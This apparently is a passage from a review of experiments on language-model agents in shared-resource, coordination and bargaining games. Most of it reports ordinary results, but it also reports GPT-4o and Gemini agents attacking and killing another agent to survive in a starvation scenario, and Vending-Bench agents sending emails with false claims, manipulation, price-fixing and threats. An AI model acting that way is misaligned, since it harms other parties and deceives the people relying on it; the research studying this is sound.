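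Newer models do not always succeed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The rules were nearly the same, except that each agent needed 7 tons a month to live. An agent could draw on its savings in a bad month, but it left the game for good when they ran out. The 7-ton requirement shouldn't matter to a group that plays well, because a full lake can supply each agent with 10 tons a month.

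Even so, all five agents survived the year in only 52.5% of the 40 runs, and at least one survived in 72.5%. When the agents could also pass binding laws, all five survived in 75% of runs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

What agents are told about each other also matters. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in advance whether they liked, trusted or listened to one another. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Positive relations usually led to better results than negative ones. But compared with giving no information about relations, positive relations made little difference to five-agent groups of GPT-4.1 and sometimes led to worse results for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen. A model's result in GovSim can therefore depend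 on a few sentences of background unrelated to fishing.

The clearest successes are still groups of copies of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 that can talk while playing the fishery version. Without talk, even the better models overuse the resource. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), total catches without talk were 207 or 400 tons, depending on how the prompt organised the agents' reasoning. Most of the models in the 2026 papers are small or mid-sized, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

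The game itself isn't hard to learn. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple programs with no language model learned by trial and error to keep the fish stock from collapsing for the whole year, and they caught 113 to 120 tons per agent. A prompted agent gets the rules in writing but doesn't get this practice.

### When there is not enough for everyone

A full GovSim lake has plenty for five careful agents, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a shared resource that can't quite meet demand. Four copies of a model each manage one household's electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 at night, so the four are 11 kWh short in total. They can store energy in their own batteries, switch off some appliances, contribute to a shared reserve and draw from it. The public grid covers any remaining shortfall.

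Each agent's instructions are to keep its own household supplied and avoid relying on the grid. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents can't talk or see each other's choices, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills itself according to how full it is. With a level of *S*, a capacity of *K* and a growth rate of *r*, it gains

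growth = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

per round. Growth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and greatest when it is half full, at *rK*/4. The researchers changed only *r*, which moved the peak growth from above the households' 11 kWh shortfall to below it.

They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below its most productive level, as a proportion of that level and averaged over all rounds. Rounds at or above the level count as zero. Each figure is the average of ten runs:

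| Peak growth per round | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The 13.75 kWh column is the abundance control. It shows that neither the prompt nor the available actions make agents drain the reserve regardless of the circumstances. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty. Households then had to take electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run, so the agents themselves bore the consequences of their earlier use.

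They could have avoided this by using slightly less electricity. At the lowest growth rate, the households needed about 1.8 kWh more per round than the reserve could replace, which is less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, or about 5% of its nighttime needs. The researchers also calculated what a central planner would do under the same rules, and the planner kept the reserve healthy in every condition.

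In a calculation, purely selfish households also preserved the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the current one. At 90%, they drained it much as the language models did, so the researchers compare the models to impatient optimisers.

More reasoning helped only one of the three models. At the highest scarcity, it cut Gemini's reserve gap from 0.46 to 0.10, while GPT's and Grok's gaps hardly changed or widened slightly. The test used one prompt and allowed no communication, so it is weak evidence of how the models would do if they could agree on a limit.

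Rehm's experiments also included lakes that shrank during the game. When capacity fell to 65 tons, the lake could supply just enough fish over the year to feed all five agents if they saved some of their early catches. They managed this in 5% of runs. When capacity fell to 56 tons, fishing alone could not feed everyone, and none of the groups without laws survived intact.

### Too much restraint in a rich lake

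Greed is dangerous when a resource is scarce, but tests with a plentiful resource can also show whether agents take too little. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares a poor lake, where the fish grow back slowly, with a rich one, where they grow back three times as fast. The agents have to eat a fixed amount every round and starve if they run out of savings. They can punish each other at a loss to themselves, see how well others are doing and vote on a shared rule. Unlike in GovSim, they don't get a formula that links their effort to their later income, so they have to work out the link from experience.

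The researchers started some groups with altruistic principles, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

In the poor lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early either way. The differences between models were small, and only the one between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o was significant.

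The models' results differed much more in the rich lake. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 because it adjusted its fishing to what it observed and cautiously fished more near the end. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on low catches and typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever principles they started with. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they caught too little, even though the lake had plenty of fish.

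If the test had used only the poor lake, cautious agents would have scored well and this failure would have gone unnoticed. Testers should therefore include at least one condition in which an agent can harm itself by taking too little.

### Does scarcity itself worsen conduct?

Scarcity clearly makes results worse, but agents may not be behaving any differently. A habit they follow throughout may become harmful only when resources run low.

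In the energy study, for example, the abundance control can't show that the agents were restrained when energy was plentiful, because they would have passed it by asking for what they needed. During the first half of the scarcest runs, GPT's households asked the reserve for about 9.5 kWh per round in total and Grok's for about 10.2. Both figures are below the 11 kWh that the households were short, so these agents were not asking for more than they needed. Gemini's households asked for about 13.6 kWh, but even that would have been sustainable in the abundance control, where growth peaked at 13.75 kWh.

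Rehm has more direct evidence that scarcity changes decisions. Agents voted on a fixed proposal to expel one named member from the fishery, and only the state of the lake and a short note in the prompt changed. When agents voted on their own expulsion, approval differed by no more than 9 percentage points between five versions of the prompt, including appeals to community and to self-interest, if fish were plentiful, but by almost 90 points if the lake couldn't feed everyone. Scarcity mostly made the agents in this experiment easier to steer, and some notes made them more willing to sacrifice themselves.

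Some models do attack other agents in an extreme case. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Agents use energy every step and die when it runs out. In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They could share energy or attack, which killed the other agent and took its energy. The prompt didn't tell them to survive.

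GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. The experiment also has no matching condition with plenty of food. In a larger simulation that did have food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally, but that world also had up to 60 agents that could reproduce. The experiment shows that some models will attack when starving, but it can't show how much of this is due to scarcity.

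Simulated businesses are closer to the work agents might actually do. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, the vending-machine contest run by Andon Labs. A language-model judge and checks against the simulation's records flagged 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About two thirds of these contained false factual claims, and the rest included manipulation, price-fixing and threats.

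Agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending such an email. If the usual rate were 12%, that would raise it to almost 18%. But the size of the effect depended on who did the judging:

| Who labelled the emails | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94–1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90–1.92 |
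| All three agree | 1.10 | 0.71–1.70 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and only the first interval excludes 1. The link remained significant when two of the three judges were enough to flag an email, so it may well be real, but the evidence for it is fragile. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although that estimate was very imprecise. Receiving a misaligned email from a partner was a stronger predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.65.

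Even a solid link would not prove that scarcity makes agents dishonest. Agents rarely checked their facts before sending an email, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the available reasoning summaries behind false claims, it found no clear intent to deceive. An agent running out of stock may have more to keep track of and so make more mistakes. But summaries leave out some of a model's reasoning, so hidden intent is also possible.

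On this evidence, I would be wary of saying that scarcity corrupts language models in general.

### Does the model already know the story?

Overfishing is a textbook example of overusing a shared resource, and a model's training data probably covers it many times. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation* raises this as an objection to games that spell out their payoffs, because a model may repeat a known answer instead of reasoning one out. The GovSim team also published its code and prompts in 2024, so newer models may have been trained on the game itself, including cases where groups agree on 10 tons each.

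The story affects the results more than it would if agents were only doing the arithmetic. GPT-4 Turbo saved the lake in every run but never saved the pasture. Translating the fishery prompts into Japanese reduced DeepSeek-V3's catch from 119 tons to 86. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version in which housemates have to remove trash before it makes their home unlivable. Of eleven models, eight survived every run of this version, while three survived every run of the fishery.

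Curvo and colleagues think the models may be more averse to losses than attracted by gains, or may have learned from their training text that people share chores. A simpler explanation may be that the models tend to name large numbers, which would ruin a lake but get a house cleaned.

Knowledge of overfishing is clearly not enough to succeed, since many models that must have been trained on texts about it still emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues also asked models to choose a catch without a group, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Even the successful groups therefore seem to have relied on their discussions as well as on anything they had learned in training.

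A tester can check for a memorised answer by changing the growth rate. If the fish multiply by 1.5 each month instead of doubling, the agents can sustainably take only a third of a full lake, or 6 whole tons each. Agents that still take 10 tons each would leave 75 tons after the first month and 37.5 after the second, then empty the lake in the third.

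## Testing turn-taking and crowding

In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, agents that take turns average 8.5 points each. An agent that always insists on its favourite option matches an alternating partner's choice only every other round, so it averages 5 points and its partner averages 3.5. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore take turns once it notices the pattern.

The agents also have to alternate in the same order. If each starts with its own favourite slot and both switch every round, they never choose the same slot.

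### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games, telling them only the rules and the points (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The models did well in prisoner's dilemmas, where a player scores more by defecting, and worse in games where they had to coordinate.

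The team then paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the two options of the Battle of the Sexes, starting with GPT-4's favourite. People often settle into this pattern when they play repeatedly. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite instead of alternating too.

Akata and colleagues tested whether their prompt had caused GPT-4's failure to alternate. They changed the order of the options, labelled them with other letters or numbers, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also gradually changed the payoffs until the other option was better for GPT-4. It still never alternated, and kept choosing whichever option gave it the higher payoff.

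However, GPT-4 could recognise the alternating pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was correct from round five onwards. It was correct from round three when it observed the same game between two other players. When it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round six. With payoffs of 10 and 7, that would earn it 71 points over ten rounds, compared with 50 for always choosing its preferred option and 85 for alternating from the start.

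Adding a prediction question is therefore an easy way to find out whether an agent has missed a pattern or just isn't acting on it. The evidence is narrow because GPT-4 is now several generations old and the researchers ran it only at temperature 0. That setting removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers, so they would have learned little from repeating a game.

Newer models seem to coordinate better. The 25 models that Affonso tested had coordination rates between 62% and 85%. Each rate combines results from the Battle of the Sexes and several other games, including one in which the players have opposite interests, so we can't tell from the rates which models took turns.

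*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves. Each agent knew its partner ran the same model, but the two couldn't exchange messages. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 means the pair did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Battle of the Sexes. In the two-slot game above, a score of 0.5 would mean that the players meet about 74% of the time, compared with 48% in the equilibrium where both choose at random. Google's small Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which would mean meeting about 6% of the time. Agents can't take turns in a single round, so a tester who needs an agent to alternate should still test it with a script that alternates.

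### Why copies crowd

In crowding games, agents do well only by choosing differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, participants earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in another for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

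| | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies were much better than people at giving the same answer but much worse at giving different ones. When they needed to differ, they clashed more often than two agents picking at random from only four answers would, even though the alphabet alone has 26 letters to choose from.

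Two copies with the same prompt choose from the same set of probabilities. If each picks option *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, they clash with probability

Σ*p<sub>k</sub>*²

When two copies of a model choose independently among *K* options, the chance that they pick the same one is at least 1/*K*, and it is that low only if both pick evenly at random. If both reason their way to the same best answer, they always clash. More reasoning may not help, because both copies can arrive at the same solution. The models often wrote that an obscure answer would be safer, but two copies can pick the same obscure answer.

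One solution is for the agents to choose at random, which works even if nothing distinguishes them. Another is a shared convention, such as "even-numbered agents use the first server and odd-numbered agents the second". With two agents and two servers, a convention can prevent every clash, but it requires a difference between the agents that they all know about.

Models don't randomise well by default. Ballestero and colleagues reduced clashes by having them write a long list of answers and then choose one at random. Raising the temperature also helped, but it made it harder for models to give matching answers, and even extreme settings left them worse than people at giving different ones. Pairs of different models clashed less than pairs of copies did. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

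Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar split between matching and differing. Three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5 when they had to differ from their copies, but above 0 when they had to match them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on both tasks. The two copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and Luna may have used those numbers as a convention.

Agents also make similar choices when nobody rewards them for it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

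Being alike can even make it harder for agents to match each other's choices. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two agents have ten turns to settle on the same lever, but their labels for the levers have been secretly scrambled so that they don't agree. Claude Opus 4.5 scored poorly when paired with a copy of itself but well with DeepSeek V3.2. Perhaps the copies kept correcting their mismatches in the same way, like two people in a corridor who both step aside in the same direction. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, being alike can be a reason to cooperate.

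### Requests to a limited system

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. An agent earned a point for requesting if the system stayed within its capacity, or for not requesting if the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or four would do so in 5 out of 16 cases, overloading the system 31.25% of the time.

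Mori and Johnson's explanation is that the agents reason alike and so act together. If *N* agents each make a request with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, then

variance of total requests = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With four agents and *p* = 1/2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of demand from 1 to 2.5, so very high and very low demand become more common.

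But acting together can't fully explain the overloads, because the larger models also made too many requests. An overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds mean an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round, which is above capacity.

Coin flips are also a hard benchmark under these payoffs. In the equilibrium where four selfish agents all use the same probability, each makes a request about 65% of the time, and they overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than these selfish agents, and only the larger ones did worse.

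Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the gap between larger and smaller models is uncertain, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how they randomised. Personality mattered a lot. With three agents and a capacity of one, a group of optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and a cautious group in 25%. But caution can leave agents with nothing, and three agents in the study went 100 rounds without getting a unit. Testers should therefore count both how often the system overloads and how often each agent gets served.

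### Two roads and one warning

Better evidence that similar agents crowd against their own interest comes from a traffic game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on that road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents saw their own recent travel times, and the researchers varied a daily message:

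| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, almost every agent switched roads every day, and the traffic jam moved with them. With the warning, about 96% of agents used the same road, apparently because they expected everyone else to move to the empty one. When 47 agents use one road and 3 use the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. The agents still rarely switched, and the jam remained after 100 rounds.

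Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. This is about what they would have averaged by tossing coins, because some people consistently took the recommended road, others consistently avoided it, and their habits roughly balanced out. In GPT groups of the same size, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than 10% of the time after the warning.

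When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the empty road. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. The group average of 71 minutes doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone whose agent is stuck on the crowded road.

The warning affected other models much less, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning brought GPT-5.4 mini down to 70–75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone, so reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

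Giving agents different information can shorten their trips. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw the travel times and 65 minutes when five received the tip and warning instead.

### Deadlock

Crowding sometimes stops all work. In the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle from computer science, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down. This is a deadlock, and it can also happen to computer programs that each hold a file another one needs.

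Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put groups of copies at this table, without letting them talk. The table shows how often they reached a deadlock or ran out of time, over 20 or 30 runs per cell:

| | All move at once | One moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
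| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Opus 4.5's failures in the second column came from waiting too often. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in failed runs, compared with 11% for Gemini, and time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. Tests should measure meals per step as well as deadlocks. Groups of Opus 4.5 and Grok agents that moved simultaneously got through about 50% more meals per step than random players, although they deadlocked far more often.

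The researchers then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each move hardly helped, leaving the failure rate at 87%. With three rounds, the rate fell to 0%. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at the same time, so the plans can clash just as the moves do, and the agents can't revise them.

A one-paragraph rule worked equally well with less overhead. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones for the left. Some neighbours then compete for the same first fork, and the loser holds nothing, so the philosophers can't all end up holding one fork while waiting for another. The rule also produced more meals per step than three rounds of messages (0.73 compared with 0.56).

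Under identical conditions, the models' failure rates ranged from 25% to 90%, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the messages and rules only on Gemini. They therefore go too far in concluding that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate.

### Theory of Scene

A rule about forks doesn't help with other tasks. Yuan and colleagues wanted instructions that would let copies of a model divide up work even when the task changes. In their test, DivvyBench, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have ten steps to collect eight targets without talking to each other. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both agents do.

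Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" wasn't enough. At temperature 0, the two never completed an episode in which they had to split up, because the names didn't settle who should take which target. Randomising is also limited here. Even if both agents pick evenly from the remaining targets, their chance of avoiding a clash four times in a row is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

The ten-step budget leaves room for some clashes, but each one wastes a step.

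Predicting what a partner will do, often called theory of mind, helped the agents split up but made it harder for them to meet. An agent that predicts what its copy will do mostly repeats its own reasoning. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet, which they could usually do without predicting, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Theory of Scene, has each agent answer two questions before it acts. Do the roles and the situation already settle who does what? And does each target need both agents, just one, or several steps in order? The agent then works out a division of labour for the whole team and does the part that belongs to its role. If both agents derive the same division, their roles keep them apart where they need to split up. The table shows how often they collected all eight targets:

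| | Must split up | Must meet | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicting the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Average success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. The question about what each target needs contributed most to this improvement, since removing it cut success on mixed tasks to 18%.

This is a strong result, but the method nearly gives the agents a convention. The instructions list the possible kinds of target, tell agents to divide them in a standard order, and rely on public roles that distinguish the agents. The gain was smaller in Overcooked, a cooking game, where agents went from 3.1 dishes per episode with prediction to 3.7 with this method.

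### Telling crowding from selfishness

An overloaded server looks much the same whether its users are greedy or just similar enough to make the same choice. A good first check is to take one round from the log, change a single agent's choice and recalculate its payoff. If the agent would have gained, selfishness is a poor explanation for its original choice. For example, a GPT agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. A defector in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would only lose by cooperating, so selfishness could explain its choice.

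Another check is to replace one copy with a different model that has the same instructions. If the clashes mostly disappear, similarity was probably the cause. The tester can also add a neutral rule for who goes first. Agents that only lacked a convention should follow it, because breaking it would hurt them too. A greedy agent in a fishery, however, still gains by exceeding its quota, and no rule about turns can satisfy two users whose agents have contradictory orders.

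A model with a low cooperation score can still coordinate often. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in Affonso's tests, coordinated at least 62% of the time.

Agents flooded Anthropic's job queue until it accepted only about one request in 20,000. This failure is harder to classify. Anthropic attributes it to conformity and suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on how to use the queue. But if sending more requests improved an agent's chance of getting a job through, an agent that slowed down alone would have lost out. Flooding the queue would then be a social dilemma, and a selfish agent could still break any agreement made in the forum. A tester could check this by rerunning the experiment with one agent that sends a request only once a minute and seeing whether fewer of its jobs get through.

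## Testing bargaining: dividing goods and agreeing prices

Some bargaining tests measure how well an agent does for its own user, and others measure how much two agents gain together. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Claiming a share and enlarging the total

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. The surplus is 20, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. At a price of 50, each side gains 10, while at 57 the seller gains 17 and the buyer 3. The agents lose the whole surplus if they fail to agree, and they lose part of it if they agree late and delay reduces the gains.

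When the agents trade two goods, the terms also change the total value they get. Suppose agent A has four bags of coffee and agent B has four boxes of tea. A values each bag of coffee at 1 and each box of tea at 3, while B values coffee at 3 and tea at 1.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coffee for 1 tea | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 coffee for 4 tea | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 coffee for 4 tea | 8 | 8 | 16 |

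The first trade splits the gain equally but wastes three quarters of the possible gain. In the second, A holds back two bags of coffee, so A gains 2 more than in the full swap and B gains 6 less. B should still accept if the alternative is no deal. A tester who looked only at A's payoff would rank the second trade highest, and one who looked only at fairness would rate the first and third equally.

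### Errors to look for

Most of the errors in this table use the price game, where the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 60:

| Error | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a loss | The seller agrees to 35 | Deals that leave either side worse off than no deal |
| Failing to walk away | The buyer's value is only 30, but the agents still agree on a price | Deals in games without a surplus |
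| Conceding too early | The buyer accepts an opening price of 58 | First offers accepted, and each side's share |
| Refusing a good deal | The buyer rejects a final offer of 55 | Failed negotiations in games with a surplus |
| Delay | The agents agree on 50 in round three when they could have done so in round one | Rounds, and the surplus after the cost of waiting |
| Missing a better deal | The agents swap one coffee for one tea | Total gain as a share of the maximum |

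An agent that says yes to everything gets a perfect agreement rate and makes at least three of these errors.

### Do models agree too quickly?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 216 people in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline.

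The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are conventional programs that estimate the other players' values from their past choices and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. They earned the most, making 74% of the possible gain in the simplest version, although other players often declined their offers. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse.

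GPT-4o scored similarly but played differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models made offers that gained them little, sometimes giving five chips for one, and the other players rarely declined. Giving five for one can be sensible, for example when the five are worth 10 cents each and the one is worth 80 cents, but many of the models' offers would have lost them money.

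Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar tendency. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map and can make non-binding deals in private. Across six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, agents closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations. The paper gives two different figures for people, 73.5% and 83.5%. Agents accepted the first proposal in 67.6% of deals and people in 56.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 79.8%, significantly higher than for people.

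Quick acceptance is less clearly a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first offers most readily and won 44.6% of its games, compared with 41.5% for people and 22% for the mixed group of agents. But when O'Neill and colleagues told the mixed agents to negotiate harder, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, so at least some of them had been giving away too much. Testers should check what an agent got by accepting quickly before counting the acceptance as an error.

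Another sign of weak bargaining is a final price that stays close to the opening one. Ríos and colleagues ran 100 price games between copies of the same model and measured where each price fell between the seller's and the buyer's limits. The correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because both prices are measured against the same two limits. Even if every game opened at 50 and closed at 48, the two measurements would rise and fall together if the limits varied between games.

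*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Agents running Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, and the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

### Accepting losses and walking away

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. They are instructed to reject any deal on which they expect to lose money.

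Suppose a buyer with low demand agrees to pay 2,500 for 60 units. It can expect to sell about 40 of them for a total of 2,400, so it loses about 100. The seller, whose costs are 1,800, gains 700. To check the deal, the seller only has to multiply the quantity by its unit cost, but the buyer also has to work out how many units it will sell.

The weakest model from each company made such errors often. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of these models' negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the top ones. GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%) accounted for nearly all of these cases, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 2.9%. The first two were the only models that did not reason at length before answering. They were also the oldest, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to reasoning and how much to age. In 79% of the loss-making deals,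 the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A few lines of code could check the profit and block such deals.

Every negotiation in this study had a surplus, so the results don't show whether the models would walk away when they should. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PieArena* with exercises from a business school's negotiation course. They first gave 326 models a case in which no price suited both sides, and eliminated those that did not reliably walk away.

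After this and other checks, the final comparison covered 13 models. All of them respected their walk-away point in at least 95% of negotiations, but that is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers had already removed those that failed.

Agents sometimes walk away from a partner that demands too much. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) covers a competition in which agents designed by people from more than 40 countries held over 180,000 negotiations. One agent was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its partners broke off talks so often that it did poorly too. Agents designed to be warm generally did better, including one that built rapport like a therapist and then used what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal.

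### What delay costs

In Liang and Xu's main experiment, copies of each model negotiated with each other. They agreed almost every time, but their score fell sharply once the researchers counted the cost of waiting:

| | Models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Surplus after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

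To price delay, the researchers gave each side a discount factor *δ* between 0.4 and 0.9, which both agents knew. A gain of *G* in round *t* is then worth

*Gδ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>

With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 100 is worth 81 in round three. With 0.4, it is worth only 16.

The benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side reasons perfectly about what the other's offers reveal. In this equilibrium, a seller that moves first proposes terms that only a buyer with high demand would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller knows that demand is low, and they agree in the next round. Sellers played by the models instead opened with about 60 units on average, halfway between high and low demand, and then haggled.

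Liang and Xu describe the setup as a stress test. The 66.2% shows that the agents responded too little to the discount factors in their prompts, which set how much value they lost by waiting. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both factors were 0.9 and still averaged 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. The figure doesn't estimate lost money, because the discount factors are only numbers in a prompt and three rounds between two programs take seconds.

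Model rankings also change when the score accounts for value lost to delay. Qwen3-Max secured 98.7% of the surplus before that loss was deducted, but it took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model. After the deduction, it came last with 50.8%.

### Against students and conventional programs

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of their negotiation course. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 negotiations. The students were always the sellers, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from being the buyer.

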